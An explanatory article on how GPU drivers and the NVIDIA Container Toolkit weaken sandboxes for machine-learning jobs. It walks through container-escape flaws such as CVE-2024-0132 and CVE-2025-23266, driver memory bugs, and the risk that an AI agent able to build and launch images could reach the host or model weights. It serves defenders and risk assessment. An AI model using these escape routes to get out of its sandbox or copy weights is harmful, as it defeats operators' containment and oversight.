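# GPU drivers and container toolkits as weak points in sandboxed machine-learning jobs

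## How does a sandboxed program get to use a GPU?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that performs many thousands of arithmetic operations in parallel. GPUs suit machine learning because training or running a model consists largely of multiplying big matrices. Most of the GPUs that do this work in data centres come from NVIDIA. A sandbox is any arrangement that limits what a program can reach, so that the program cannot read or damage the rest of the machine. But to compute anything on a GPU, a sandboxed program has to reach the GPU driver, which is a large body of privileged software.

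This is a practical problem wherever an organisation runs code it does not fully trust on GPU machines. A researcher's script may pull in dozens of packages from the internet. A cloud customer may upload an image (a bundle of files and programs) that nobody at the cloud company has inspected. An AI agent may write a program and run it immediately. Some of these machines hold model weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Others hold no weights but have credentials for the storage that does, or a network route to it.

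### Kernels, system calls and three kinds of boundary

An operating system such as Linux has a privileged core, the kernel, which controls memory, files and devices. Everything else, from a web browser to a Python script, runs in user space, where the processor blocks direct access to hardware and to other programs' memory. When a program needs something from the kernel, it makes a system call, which passes control to the kernel. The kernel checks the request, does the work and returns the result.

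Linux represents a GPU as a special file. General system calls such as open, read and write cover most of what programs do with ordinary files, but none of them can express a request such as "reserve some memory on this card". Linux therefore provides ioctl, a system call that sends a device-specific command, usually with a data structure, to the driver behind the file. The part of the driver that receives the command, called the kernel driver, runs with the kernel's full privileges, so a programming error in it is an error in the kernel.

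A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the host, meaning the physical machine or its main operating system. Linux creates containers by combining several kernel features, which are listed by the Open Container Initiative, the publisher of the standard for programs that create containers. Namespaces give the container its own process list, network and table of mounted filesystems. Control groups (cgroups) limit resources, and security modules such as SELinux and AppArmor add further rules. The host's kernel enforces these restrictions and also handles the container's system calls. If a program in the container can trigger a flaw in that kernel, it may gain access to the host's files, processes or kernel, which is called a container escape.

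gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. It intercepts the program's system calls and handles them in a process named the sentry, which gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design document for the project's GPU support, describes as in essence a version of the Linux kernel written in the Go language. The sentry runs in user space and inside a sandbox of its own, so an attacker who takes it over can still make only a limited set of system calls to the host. GPUs are an awkward case for this design. The sentry can imitate a filesystem, but it cannot imitate NVIDIA's driver, so a component named nvproxy checks the program's driver commands and forwards them to the real driver on the host.

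A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel, on virtual hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. The processor helps keep the guest out of the host's memory. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls that one virtual machine, but must still find a flaw in the hypervisor, or in one of the devices it provides, to reach the host. A virtual machine has no GPU unless the operator gives it one, and how the operator does so determines which kernel runs the driver.

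### From a line of Python to the GPU

Suppose a Python program uses PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, to multiply two matrices with the line `c = a @ b`. Each is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of 16-bit numbers and takes up 32 mebibytes. PyTorch's compiled code typically passes the operation to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear-algebra library, which picks a GPU function suited to the size of the matrices. (Such a function is also called a "kernel", but it is unrelated to the operating system's kernel.) cuBLAS relies on CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, whose lowest user-space layer is a library named libcuda.so. Up to this point, everything has happened inside the program's own process, so a sandbox has had nothing to check.

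To get any further, libcuda.so needs the kernel driver, which it reaches through three device files:

- `/dev/nvidiactl` takes commands that concern the driver as a whole.
- `/dev/nvidia0` stands for the first GPU; a second one would be `/dev/nvidia1`.
- `/dev/nvidia-uvm` belongs to unified memory, a scheme that lets the CPU and the GPU use the same allocation.

The kernel module nvidia.ko handles the first two files, and nvidia-uvm.ko handles the third. The second module provides unified memory, which moves a page between processors when one of them touches a page held by the other. In 2023, gVisor's engineers found only one use of unified memory in PyTorch outside its test code, but they list `/dev/nvidia-uvm` among the files that a GPU program is known to require. A sandbox therefore has to expose nvidia-uvm.ko even to jobs that don't use unified memory.

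When the program first uses the GPU, libcuda.so opens these files and sends a series of ioctls. Most of them create objects inside the driver, such as a block of GPU memory or a channel for submitting work. The driver returns a numeric handle for each object, and later commands use the handle to refer to it. By default, the driver prevents one open control file from using objects that belong to another, to keep programs separate.

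gVisor's document notes that application data, such as the matrices, generally does not flow through ioctls; programs read and write memory that the driver has mapped for them. Mapping makes a range of the program's own addresses refer to other memory, here the GPU's, so that ordinary reads and writes reach it without a system call. To set up a mapping, the library opens a device file afresh, sends an ioctl that ties the newly opened file to a particular piece of memory, and makes the system call mmap on that file. In July 2026, Doubleword's *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts* recorded 24 open NVIDIA files and 26 mappings of them in a single running CUDA process, probably largely because of this procedure.

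Once PyTorch has copied both matrices to GPU memory, the multiplication can start. It would be natural to expect one more ioctl here, with a command that means "multiply". There usually is none. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) traces the actual sequence:

1. The user-space driver writes the GPU's instructions into a buffer in mapped memory, the pushbuffer.
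2. It adds an entry to a queue, the GPFIFO. The entry is 64 bits long and holds the address and length of the new instructions.
3. It advances the queue's pointer and writes the channel's identifier to a special register, the doorbell.
4. An engine on the GPU fetches the entry, works out where the instructions are and reads them straight from the pushbuffer.

The kernel driver takes no part in these four steps. PyTorch also keeps GPU memory for reuse after a calculation finishes, so a program can run thousands of multiplications with few further ioctls. Ioctls carry the control commands, which create, map and free things, while mapped memory carries both the data and the instructions for the GPU's work. The usual summary, that commands go through ioctls and data through mapped memory, is therefore right about commands only if it means control commands. A filter on ioctls can restrict which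 driver objects a program obtains, but the instructions that the program then sends to the GPU don't pass through it.

### How a GPU container starts

A container normally has none of these device files. It also lacks a suitable libcuda.so, because NVIDIA requires the user-space and kernel parts of the driver to have matching versions, and the image's builder can't know which version each host will have. Operators therefore usually install the driver on the host, and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit copies or mounts what the container needs when it starts.

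For years it did so by means of a hook, a program that the container runtime runs at a fixed point in a container's life. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* and an analysis by the cloud-security company Wiz give the same order of events:

1. A user enters `docker run`. Docker assembles the container's configuration and passes it to containerd, a background service that manages images and running containers.
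2. Where containerd would otherwise call runc, the standard program for creating containers, it calls nvidia-container-runtime. This is a thin wrapper. It adds a "prestart" hook to the configuration and then calls runc itself.
3. runc creates the container's namespaces and prepares its file tree from the image. Then it pauses and runs the hook.
4. The hook reads the configuration to find out which GPUs the container should receive and calls nvidia-container-cli, which mounts the device files, driver libraries and utilities into the container's file tree.
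5. runc resumes, applies the remaining restrictions and starts the program that the image specifies.

Only the last program is untrusted. Everything before it is the host's own software, which in a standard Docker installation runs as root, the unrestricted administrator account.

Steps 3 and 4 deserve the most attention. Under the Open Container Initiative's rules, a prestart hook runs in the runtime's namespace, so it has the host's view of the filesystem rather than the container's. It also runs before pivot_root, the operation that makes the container's file tree the only one its processes can reach. Under the same rules, cgroups and SELinux or AppArmor labels may not be in place yet when a closely related hook, createRuntime, runs. Wiz likewise concluded that NVIDIA's hook performs risky filesystem operations from the host while key controls are still missing. The hook works on a file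 tree that came from the image, so a privileged host program handles files and links that a stranger may have deliberately arranged. Flaws in the toolkit have let such images reach the host's files.

The Open Container Initiative's runtime standard deprecates prestart hooks in favour of several narrower kinds. *OCI Runtime Spec v1.1* (2023) also cleared up a long-standing confusion about when prestart hooks run by changing the text to match what runc already did.

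### From hooks to a list of devices

The newer method, the Container Device Interface (CDI), uses a written specification instead of a program that works out on the spot what to mount. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the CDI project, publishes a sample specification that lists device files, host files to mount, environment variables and hooks. A container runtime that supports CDI reads the specification and makes the changes itself, with the same code it uses for any other device or mount.

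According to NVIDIA's *Support for Container Device Interface*, a service on the host writes the specification when an administrator installs or upgrades the toolkit or the driver, and again at each reboot. In a just-in-time variant, NVIDIA's runtime wrapper generates a specification in memory for the devices that a container requests. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the toolkit show that version 1.18.0 made this variant the default and deprecated the older "legacy" mode, though NVIDIA still supports it. On Kubernetes, which many organisations use to schedule containers across a cluster, the change came with version 25.10.0 of NVIDIA's GPU Operator, the add-on that manages GPU software. The cluster's own container runtime now injects the GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support*. The same page explains how to switch CDI off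 and return to the old stack, so the version number alone does not show which path a cluster uses.

CDI removes a lot of privileged code from the start-up sequence. Wiz noted that systems using CDI never ran the code containing the flaw it found in 2024. But NVIDIA's CDI specifications still call for several small hooks, which create links, refresh the container's index of shared libraries and adjust how GPUs appear to the program. At least one is protective, since NVIDIA warns that disabling a required hook can expose more GPUs to some graphics programs than the container requested.

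Most of these are createContainer hooks. The program file comes from the host but runs in the container's namespace, again before pivot_root. This confines the hook more tightly than the old one, but it causes a problem with user namespaces. Kubernetes can use a user namespace to map a container's root account to an unprivileged account on the host, so that a process that escapes has little power there. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 26.3.1 of the GPU Operator list user namespaces as unsupported. Inside one, the hook runs as the unprivileged account and cannot read the container's configuration file, so the container fails to start. NVIDIA's workaround is to leave user namespaces off for any job that requests a GPU, which removes a useful safeguard from the machines where an escape might do the most damage.

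### Two meanings of "GPU passthrough"

People use "GPU passthrough" for two arrangements with very different consequences for security.

The first is device sharing, which both the hook path and CDI provide. The container receives the host driver's device files, and the host's kernel driver handles its commands. Several containers and the host can share one GPU. gVisor with nvproxy also shares the device, but the sentry filters the program's ioctls before reissuing them to the same host driver.

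The second is PCI passthrough, which assigns a whole physical GPU to a virtual machine. PCI is the family of standards for connecting such cards to a computer. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes the technique for Docker Sandboxes, a product that can run workloads in virtual machines. The host detaches the GPU from its own NVIDIA driver and attaches it to VFIO, a Linux feature for handing devices to virtual machines. The sandboxed workload then controls the GPU directly. Nothing else can be using the GPU. Docker still labels the feature experimental, but large clouds have used the technique for years, and gVisor's document says Google Compute Engine uses it to give GPUs to its virtual machines.

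| Boundary | Kernel that handles ordinary system calls | Kernel that runs the NVIDIA driver |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Host's | Host's |
| gVisor with nvproxy | The sentry, in user space | Host's |
| Virtual machine with PCI passthrough | Guest's | Guest's |

gVisor, in the middle row, replaces the host's kernel for nearly everything a program does, but the GPU driver is the large exception.

A GPU cannot serve a container and a virtual machine in these two ways at once. Version 26.7.0 of the GPU Operator lets containers and virtual machines use different GPUs on the same machine, and it initially advertises each eligible card for both uses. NVIDIA lists a known issue in which the scheduler allocates the same card to a container and a virtual machine. The claim that the software prepares first succeeds, and the other fails.

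The two arrangements can, however, be nested, and in the cloud they often are. A customer rents a virtual machine that has a GPU by PCI passthrough, installs the NVIDIA driver in it and runs several containers that share the device. The virtual machine is the containers' host, so a flaw in the driver exposes it and every container in it, while the hypervisor still separates them from the cloud's physical machine. If the model weights are in the same virtual machine as the untrusted job, the hypervisor does not protect them from that job.

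An untrusted job in a GPU container can try to attack the setup tool (the toolkit and its hooks), the kernel driver, or the GPU's hardware and firmware. Firmware is the software that runs on small processors inside the card. The setup tool is exposed only briefly, as the container starts, but an attacker who supplies the image can prepare in advance. The kernel driver is exposed for as long as the job runs. With PCI passthrough, the guest runs its own setup tool and driver, so the physical host doesn't need them, but the card is still attached to the host. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel gains direct control of the card, with no host driver in between.

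## How did flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit let containers reach the host?

In September 2024 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in its Container Toolkit (CVE numbers are public labels for known security flaws). Researchers at Wiz had found that a specially built image could use it to reach the host's files. NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. *CVE-2024-0132 Detail* (2024), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists every version up to 1.16.1 as vulnerable in its default configuration.

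More flaws followed in 2025 and 2026. Those whose details are public follow the same pattern. An outsider supplies an image, and privileged software on the host mishandles something in it during start-up, before the image's own program runs.

### A path that changed its meaning

CVE-2024-0132 is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something and then acts on it after it has changed. Suppose a print shop's customers leave documents in a shared folder. The shop's program opens a file named "poster", counts one page and charges for it. A minute later it opens "poster" again to print it. If the customer has meanwhile saved a 300-page document under that name, the shop prints 300 pages for the price of one. File names often cause this problem because the operating system looks up the name again each time a program uses it. The shop could avoid it by first copying the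 document to a private folder, then counting and printing the copy.

The toolkit's mistake lay in its support for CUDA forward compatibility, an exception to the rule that the two parts of NVIDIA's driver must match. An image built with a recent CUDA release can carry its own, newer driver libraries, which also work with a somewhat older kernel driver on the host. The toolkit looked for these libraries in a particular directory of the image and mounted them again in the container's standard library directory. Wiz worked out the procedure from the source code:

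1. During initialisation, the toolkit searched the image's directory for names that matched a pattern. It followed any links and stored the resulting paths, all of which lay inside the container.
2. Later it went through the stored paths one by one. It put the host's location for the container's file tree in front of each path and asked the kernel to mount the result.
3. The kernel looked up each path again, from the host's side.

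The toolkit's own mounts could change the file layout between the first step and the last, before any of the attacker's programs ran. An attacker could arrange an image so that one mount changed what the next stored path referred to. A path that had named an ordinary file during the check then named a link leading out of the container's file tree. The kernel followed the link and mounted the host's root directory inside the container. Wiz also noticed that the toolkit never confirmed that the paths it had found were regular files, although the pattern was clearly meant to match files.

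According to Wiz, an attacker could exploit this flaw without relying on luck, because the order of the mounts was predictable and the attacker could prepare the image to suit it. Flaws of this kind often do depend on luck, since the attacker has to make a swap within a fraction of a second. SUSE's *Security update for nvidia-container-toolkit* (2025), a notice from a Linux distributor, lists one severity rating of 9.0, based on the attack being easy, and another of 8.3, based on it being hard. The 9.0 rating fits Wiz's description better.

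### From reading files to controlling the host

The host's files were read-only in the container, so the attacker could not change them. Wiz called this a frustrating limitation, but it matters less for the theft of model weights, because copying a file only requires reading it. The first stage of the attack could be enough to steal the weights if they were on the host's disk, or if the host kept credentials for the storage that held them.

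Wiz then gained full control through a Unix socket, a special file that programs on the same machine use to exchange messages. A read-only mount stops programs from altering files, but connecting to a socket and sending a message through it doesn't alter any file, so the host's sockets still worked from inside the container.

One of the sockets belonged to Docker, whose background service listens on it for instructions to start and stop containers. In a standard installation, this service runs as root, so anyone who can send it instructions can ask for a privileged container, which has few of the usual restrictions. Wiz's researchers did this, and from the new container they could write to any file on the host, monitor network traffic and attach a debugger to running processes.

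Wiz also tested the flaw at cloud companies and found several where it could exploit the toolkit. It reported that in some cases the flaw allowed full compromise of a Kubernetes cluster shared by several tenants. In such a cluster, an ordinary container may be all that separates one customer's job from another's. Wiz did not name the providers or say how many there were, so the scale of the problem is unclear. Its findings do show that companies were relying on containers to separate paying customers on GPU machines.

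### Why gVisor was affected

gVisor's sentry protects the host from many flaws in Linux, but it was no protection against CVE-2024-0132, because the damaging operation was not a system call from the sandboxed program. The toolkit made the mount itself, from the host, while the container was still starting. By the time the program ran, the host's directories were part of the file tree that gVisor had been told to provide.

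Wiz confirmed that the flaw exposed host files and directories to a gVisor container. Its findings suggested that full control of the host was also possible, but it did not demonstrate this publicly. Wiz wrote that the same step through Docker's socket might not work unchanged on certain Linux distributions and that the attack would need adjusting there, but it published no adjusted version. Google's gVisor team reviewed the article before Wiz published it.

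These flaws could have exposed the host's files to a GPU container even if gVisor, including its sentry, had no errors, and the fix had to come from NVIDIA.

### The repairs and the bypass

NVIDIA released its first fix in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit, and version 24.6.2 of the GPU Operator brought it to Kubernetes clusters. Wiz withheld the technical details for some months afterwards because NVIDIA's security team had found that the patch was incomplete, and describing the original flaw would have helped attackers bypass the patch.

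The bypass received its own identifier, CVE-2025-23359. It was another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw through which a crafted image could reach the host's filesystem, and it affected every version up to 1.17.3. According to *CVE-2025-23359*, a summary in Wiz's vulnerability database, the flaw has a severity score of 8.3, and researchers at Trend Micro reported it independently.

Between the first patch and the second, NVIDIA repaired other errors in how the toolkit handled images:

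- Version 1.17.0 corrected CVE-2024-0134, in which links that the toolkit created during start-up could end up outside the container's file tree.
- Version 1.17.3 changed how the toolkit runs ldconfig, the standard Linux program that builds an index of shared libraries. By default the toolkit would now accept only the host's own ldconfig, not one from the image, and it would run a temporary copy of the program instead of the original.
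- In January 2025 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2024-0135. The record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, says that a crafted image could lead to the modification of a program file on the host.

NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23359 in version 1.17.4 by no longer mounting compatibility libraries from the image by default, a more drastic change than adding another check to the mounting code. The libraries stayed where they were, and programs that needed them had to be configured to find them there. Administrators could restore the old behaviour with a setting, but Wiz advised against doing so in production.

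Removing a dangerous operation is a sounder repair than guarding it, because nobody then has to foresee every arrangement of files an attacker might try. But removal also breaks things for users who depended on the operation. AWS states in its documentation that the machine images for its SageMaker AI service keep the legacy behaviour by default and mount the libraries automatically. This alone doesn't make the service vulnerable, since its exposure also depends on the toolkit version and on who may supply containers. It does show that a large cloud company found the safer default inconvenient enough to keep the older one.

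NVIDIA soon restored automatic support. Version 1.17.5 added a dedicated hook that checked whether the image's libraries were newer than the host's driver and, if so, wrote a small configuration file in the container that pointed programs to those libraries. The hook mounted nothing, so it could not repeat the error behind CVE-2024-0132 or its bypass, but it contained a different error.

### A root process with the image's settings

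Wiz's researchers demonstrated the next flaw they found, CVE-2025-23266, at the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest in May 2025. Its severity score is again 9.0. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described the flaw two days later.

This time the cause was environment variables, named settings that a process normally passes to any program it starts. They can hold a preferred language or a list of directories to search for programs. A container image can define its own variables, which ordinarily affect only the software inside the container.

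Some environment variables, however, change how Linux loads a program. One of them names an extra library to load before the program's own code begins. Developers use it for debugging, but it is dangerous for a privileged program because whoever sets the variable can run their own code with that program's privileges.

The toolkit's new createContainer hook ran as root. Wiz explained that such a hook inherits the container image's environment variables when none are specified for it, and the toolkit did not specify any. The hook's working directory was also the container's file tree, so the loader could find an attacker's library there. As a result, a root process on the host loaded and ran code from the image.

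The hook ran before pivot_root, while the host's files were still accessible, so the container's namespace did not protect them. In Wiz's demonstration, code from the image created a file in the host's root directory.

The 2024 flaw at first gave an attacker only read access to the host's files, and taking control required a further step. CVE-2025-23266 gave root access immediately, and Wiz exploited it with a three-line image definition. According to Wiz, the danger was greatest at cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines, where an attacker could have stolen or altered other customers' data and models.

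Version 1.17.8 fixed the flaw with a small configuration change. kidbomb's *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)* compares the hook's configuration before and after the update. The new configuration gives each hook an explicit list of environment variables, with a single entry that turns debugging output off. Because of this list, the hook inherits no variables from the image. NVIDIA's release notes mention only that the company added a debugging variable to the hooks, not that the change fixes a critical vulnerability.

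kidbomb's test also raises a doubt about how many installations were open to attack. To reproduce the flaw on version 1.17.7, the author had to select a particular compatibility setting, and NVIDIA's release notes give a different one as the default for that version. Some default installations of 1.17.7 may therefore have been safer than the official range suggests. NVIDIA's bulletin makes no such exception.

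### An index written in the wrong place

The same bulletin covered CVE-2025-23267, which Lei Wang and Min Yao of Huawei Cloud had found. The flaw was in another hook, which refreshes the container's index of shared libraries after the toolkit adds NVIDIA's. Li (2025) explains the cause in *CVE-2025-23267*, a message to a security mailing list. The hook ran the host's ldconfig with the container's file tree as its root directory, but didn't isolate it in any other way. An image could contain a link at the location where ldconfig writes its index, and that link could lead out of the container through the kernel's process information. ldconfig would then overwrite a file on the host.

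NVIDIA scored the flaw at 8.5 and listed its effects as data tampering and denial of service, with no loss of confidential data. Li thought an attacker might also be able to use it to take over the host. Linux programs consult the host's library index when they start, so an attacker who replaced that index might direct them to a malicious library. Li did not demonstrate this, but it is plausible, and an operator deciding how quickly to install the update would have been unwise to rely on NVIDIA's milder description.

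NVIDIA had already strengthened this hook in version 1.17.5, which made it run ldconfig from a copy held in memory, and in version 1.17.7, which ran the hook in isolated namespaces. The bulletin still lists 1.17.7 as vulnerable and 1.17.8 as the first fixed version. According to the developers' release text, reposted by NewReleases as *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.17.9*, version 1.17.9 added a safer way to resolve paths in the kernel's process information.

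### The common fault

| Flaw | What the image controlled | What privileged software did with it | Repaired in | CDI mode affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | The layout of its file tree | Mounted a path it had checked earlier | 1.16.2 (bypass: 1.17.4) | No |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Environment variables | Started a root process that obeyed them | 1.17.8 | Yes |
| CVE-2025-23267 | Links in its file tree | Wrote a file through a link | 1.17.8 | Yes |

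In all three cases, code with root privileges on the host acted on input that an attacker controlled during start-up, before the container's restrictions were fully in place. The programming errors themselves had little in common, so a developer who had learned to distrust file paths after the first might not have thought to distrust environment variables.

Every GPU container needs its file tree prepared before it can start, but the NVIDIA Container Toolkit did more privileged work on untrusted files than this strictly required. It searched the image for libraries, mounted parts of the container onto other parts and rewrote the library index, largely so that images would work without modification. Each of these conveniences required a root process to interpret something in the image. CUDA forward compatibility alone was involved in CVE-2024-0132, its bypass and CVE-2025-23266. The flaws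 can partly be explained as ordinary bugs, which NVIDIA fixed, since every container runtime has to do some privileged work on untrusted files and careful code can handle hostile input.

Some of NVIDIA's later changes address the general problem. Version 1.18.0 lets administrators disable individual hooks when they generate a CDI specification, and it no longer includes one obsolete hook by default. Version 1.18.1 adopted os.Root, a feature of the Go programming language, according to NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.18.1*. os.Root opens files relative to a chosen directory and blocks any path that would lead outside it, so the program no longer has to check a path first and trust it afterwards. This protects only file operations that go through os.Root and does nothing about inputs that aren't paths.

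### Does CDI solve the problem?

The Container Device Interface (CDI) looked like the obvious workaround for CVE-2024-0132 because it bypassed the faulty code. According to the National Vulnerability Database, the flaw does not affect systems that use CDI.

However, in versions before 1.17.5, the two flaws in NVIDIA's July 2025 bulletin affected only CDI mode, the newer method. *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), in which the French computer-security team CERT-Renater reproduces NVIDIA's text, lists all versions up to 1.17.7 as affected by both flaws, with that exception for legacy mode. An administrator who switched to CDI in late 2024 as a precaution would have avoided CVE-2024-0132 but exposed the machine to two flaws that nobody had yet reported. A colleague who stayed in legacy mode and installed version 1.17.4 would have been safe from all of the flaws in the table, at least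 until the next update.

CVE-2025-23266 affected createContainer hooks, which remain in NVIDIA's CDI specifications. Legacy mode became vulnerable in version 1.17.5, when NVIDIA introduced the dedicated compatibility hook.

CDI is still an improvement, because an administrator can read in advance what a container will receive, and the runtime's general mounting code presumably gets more scrutiny than code for GPUs alone. But a machine in CDI mode runs NVIDIA's hooks as root on a file tree from the image. Version 1.18.0 made a form of CDI the default, so any remaining fault in those hooks affects more machines than it would have in 2024.

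Sources disagree about which versions of the GPU Operator for Kubernetes contained the two July 2025 flaws. Wiz lists all versions up to and including 25.3.1 as affected, while NVIDIA's bulletin lists versions only up to 25.3.0 and gives 25.3.1 as the fixed version. The bulletin is more reliable here, because NVIDIA's release notes for the GPU Operator show that 25.3.1 already included toolkit version 1.17.8, which fixed the flaws. Those notes mention the flaws only under 25.3.2, which may have caused the confusion.

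### The flaw of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24260, another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The official record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), gives it a severity of 8.5 and rates the attack as difficult to carry out. The flaw affects every version of the toolkit up to 1.19.0 and of the GPU Operator up to 26.3.1, and it could let an attacker run code, gain privileges and tamper with data.

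The record does not specify which operation was at fault and, unlike the entry for CVE-2024-0132, does not exempt CDI. CDI had been the default for several releases by then, so NVIDIA would probably have mentioned an exemption if there was one, but the omission doesn't prove that CDI mode was vulnerable. The record does show that the type of error Wiz found in 2024 was still present, or had returned, after almost two years of repairs that included the move to os.Root.

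Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists version 1.19.1 as the fixed version and offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so operators had to update. The release notes again gave them little reason to hurry. NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.19.1* lists seven changes, such as a corrected default directory and support for another graphics library, and describes none of them as a security fix.

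Distributors add further delay. Amazon Linux shipped its fix on 20 July 2026, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), nearly three weeks after the disclosure. SUSE's critical update of 24 November 2025 still covered CVE-2024-0132, fourteen months after NVIDIA disclosed the flaw.

### Who was exposed?

Wiz estimated that the 2024 flaw affected about 35% of cloud environments and the July 2025 flaw about 37%. Wiz found both flaws and sells a product that detects vulnerable installations. Its estimates indicate how common the toolkit is, but not what share of machines an outsider could have attacked, because that depends on who can get a container image to run.

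Wiz told defenders to disregard whether a machine was reachable from the internet, because an attacker could deliver a malicious container image without connecting to the machine directly. The attacker might be a customer of a service that accepts containers, might have tampered with an image repository, or might persuade a developer to try a promising package. Wiz advised operators to first update the machines that run public or untrusted images.

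An organisation that builds all its own images, and runs outsiders' code only inside them, faces much less risk from the toolkit, but it also has to control the containers' settings. kidbomb points out that a container's configuration values come from several places, so a platform that lets users choose environment variables for a trusted image could also have been vulnerable to CVE-2025-23266. An AI agent that can build images and launch them on GPU machines has the same opportunities for attack as a customer who supplies images, while an agent that can only run code in a container that has already started is in a weaker position.

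There is no public evidence that criminals or spies have used any of these flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) shows that this flaw is not in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. GCVE (2025) includes a US government assessment of CVE-2025-23266 that found no exploitation, but it dates from 18 July 2025, only three days after NVIDIA's bulletin. OffSeq, a threat tracker, had no report of attacks using the 2026 flaw as of 13 November 2026. This is mildly reassuring, but an escape of this kind takes place inside a cloud company's own machines, where outside observers would see little of it. A thief who only read the weights through a read-only mount would also have changed no files on the host.

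## How much of the host does a flaw in the GPU driver put at risk?

In the worst case, a flaw in the GPU driver puts the entire host at risk. Linux does not isolate drivers from the rest of the kernel, so an attacker who can make NVIDIA's driver write to an address of their choosing can change the kernel's own data. That data includes the account each process runs under and the namespaces that confine it, so changing a few bytes can give a job in a container root access to the host.

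A driver flaw can put memory at risk as well as files. An organisation may encrypt its model weights on disk, but a server ordinarily holds them unencrypted in CPU or GPU memory while it answers requests. The kernel can read CPU memory, and the driver controls which process can map which part of GPU memory. A job that took over the kernel could therefore copy a neighbouring job's weights from memory without reading any files.

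Building all images in-house avoids most of the problems with the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, but it helps much less against driver flaws. Any program in the container can send commands to the driver, including one an AI agent has just written.

### Objects, handles and firmware

Most of the driver's work happens in nvidia.ko. Its core, the resource manager, keeps a tree of everything that programs have created on the GPU. The top of the tree is a client, which represents one program's connection to the driver. The GPUs that the program has requested are below the client, and blocks of memory, channels for submitting work and other objects are below the GPUs. When a program frees an object, the resource manager also frees everything below it.

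To map some GPU memory, a program sends handles for the client, the device and the memory. The driver has to check that they all exist, belong to this program and fit together. Some objects also refer to objects on other branches, and several threads in a program can send commands about the same object at once. One thread may be freeing a block of memory while another is mapping it. If the driver gets the order wrong, it can use an object that no longer exists.

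The nvidia-uvm.ko module often needs memory that nvidia.ko allocated, so the two modules call each other inside the kernel. One can then pass on a request that the other wasn't written to handle.

The GPU driver takes long, structured requests from whatever program is running. Few drivers handle such input; a keyboard driver, for example, takes short, uniform messages from a device that somebody chose to plug in. The security company Quarkslab probed the GPU driver's memory functions in 2025 and found that unprivileged users can reach most of its ioctls, the calls programs use to send it requests. This access is deliberate, since ordinary programs need CUDA, but it means that following the usual advice to run containers without root does not stop them from reaching the driver.

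Part of the resource manager's work now runs on the card. NVIDIA GPUs since the Turing generation of 2018 contain a small processor called the GPU System Processor, or GSP. The kernel driver loads NVIDIA's firmware onto the GSP, which then does much of the GPU setup and management that older drivers did on the CPU. An error in that firmware does not directly corrupt the host kernel's memory, as an error in nvidia.ko could. But the firmware still handles requests that originate in untrusted programs, and the kernel driver has to act on its replies.

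### What NVIDIA published in 2022

NVIDIA began publishing the source code of its Linux kernel modules in 2022, and since 2024 it has recommended these open modules for both consumer and server hardware. Outsiders can therefore read the driver code that runs in the host's kernel, but the user-space libraries, including libcuda.so, and the GSP firmware remain closed.

The header files published in NVIDIA's repository helped at least one team find flaws. These files define the data structure that each command expects, and Quarkslab's engineers used them to call the driver directly instead of going through NVIDIA's libraries. Without the files, they would have had to work out those structures from compiled code or recorded traffic.

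People who are good at reading compiled programs can still find flaws in closed code. LevelBlue's *Reversing NVIDIA's CVE-2026-24190* examines the closed Windows driver and describes its errors in detail. The two cases don't settle whether openness raised the overall rate of discovery. Simply comparing reports from before and after 2022 wouldn't settle it either, because GPU servers became much more valuable over the same years, which gave researchers and thieves a new reason to look for flaws.

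Openness has a benefit that is easier to see. Anyone can inspect a repair, and in Quarkslab's case the inspection turned up something.

### Two ordinary bugs that combined badly

On 14 October 2025, Quarkslab published its findings on two bugs that together let an unprivileged local program read and write the kernel's memory.

CVE-2025-23300 was a null-pointer error in the path between the two modules. A program can request that nvidia-uvm.ko bring memory allocated by nvidia.ko into the unified memory scheme. One unusual type of memory belongs to no GPU, so the field that normally identifies its GPU is empty, and the code used that field without checking it. After an error of this kind, the kernel usually kills the process it was working for and keeps running, which Linux developers call an oops.

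An oops in a driver would normally count as a nuisance. This one mattered because of CVE-2025-23280, a use-after-free, in which a program goes on using memory that it has already given up. (A hotel receptionist who never heard that a guest had left might keep sending that guest's post to room 12, where a stranger now reads it.)

During certain operations, nvidia.ko keeps a small record of the thread doing the work. It stored this record on the thread's kernel stack, which is memory that the kernel releases when the thread ends, and added the record's address to a tree shared across the driver. The driver normally removed the entry when the operation finished. If an oops killed the thread partway through, the kernel released the stack but the entry stayed in the tree. Opening a GPU's device file afterwards made the driver follow the stale address. If an attacker had gained control of that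 memory by then, the driver would treat the attacker's data as part of its tree. Quarkslab's engineers built a working demonstration that used this flaw to gain root access.

The demonstration ran on a laptop with a small NVIDIA GPU, from an ordinary process rather than a container, and relied on the laptop's webcam driver to control the released memory. GPU servers seldom have webcams, and a container would not normally have access to one, so an attacker there would need another way to control that memory. The attack was also sensitive to timing, and Quarkslab expected it to fail on most machines under constant heavy load. These limits suggest that the published attack would not work unchanged in a data centre, but they are weaker evidence that nobody could build one that does.

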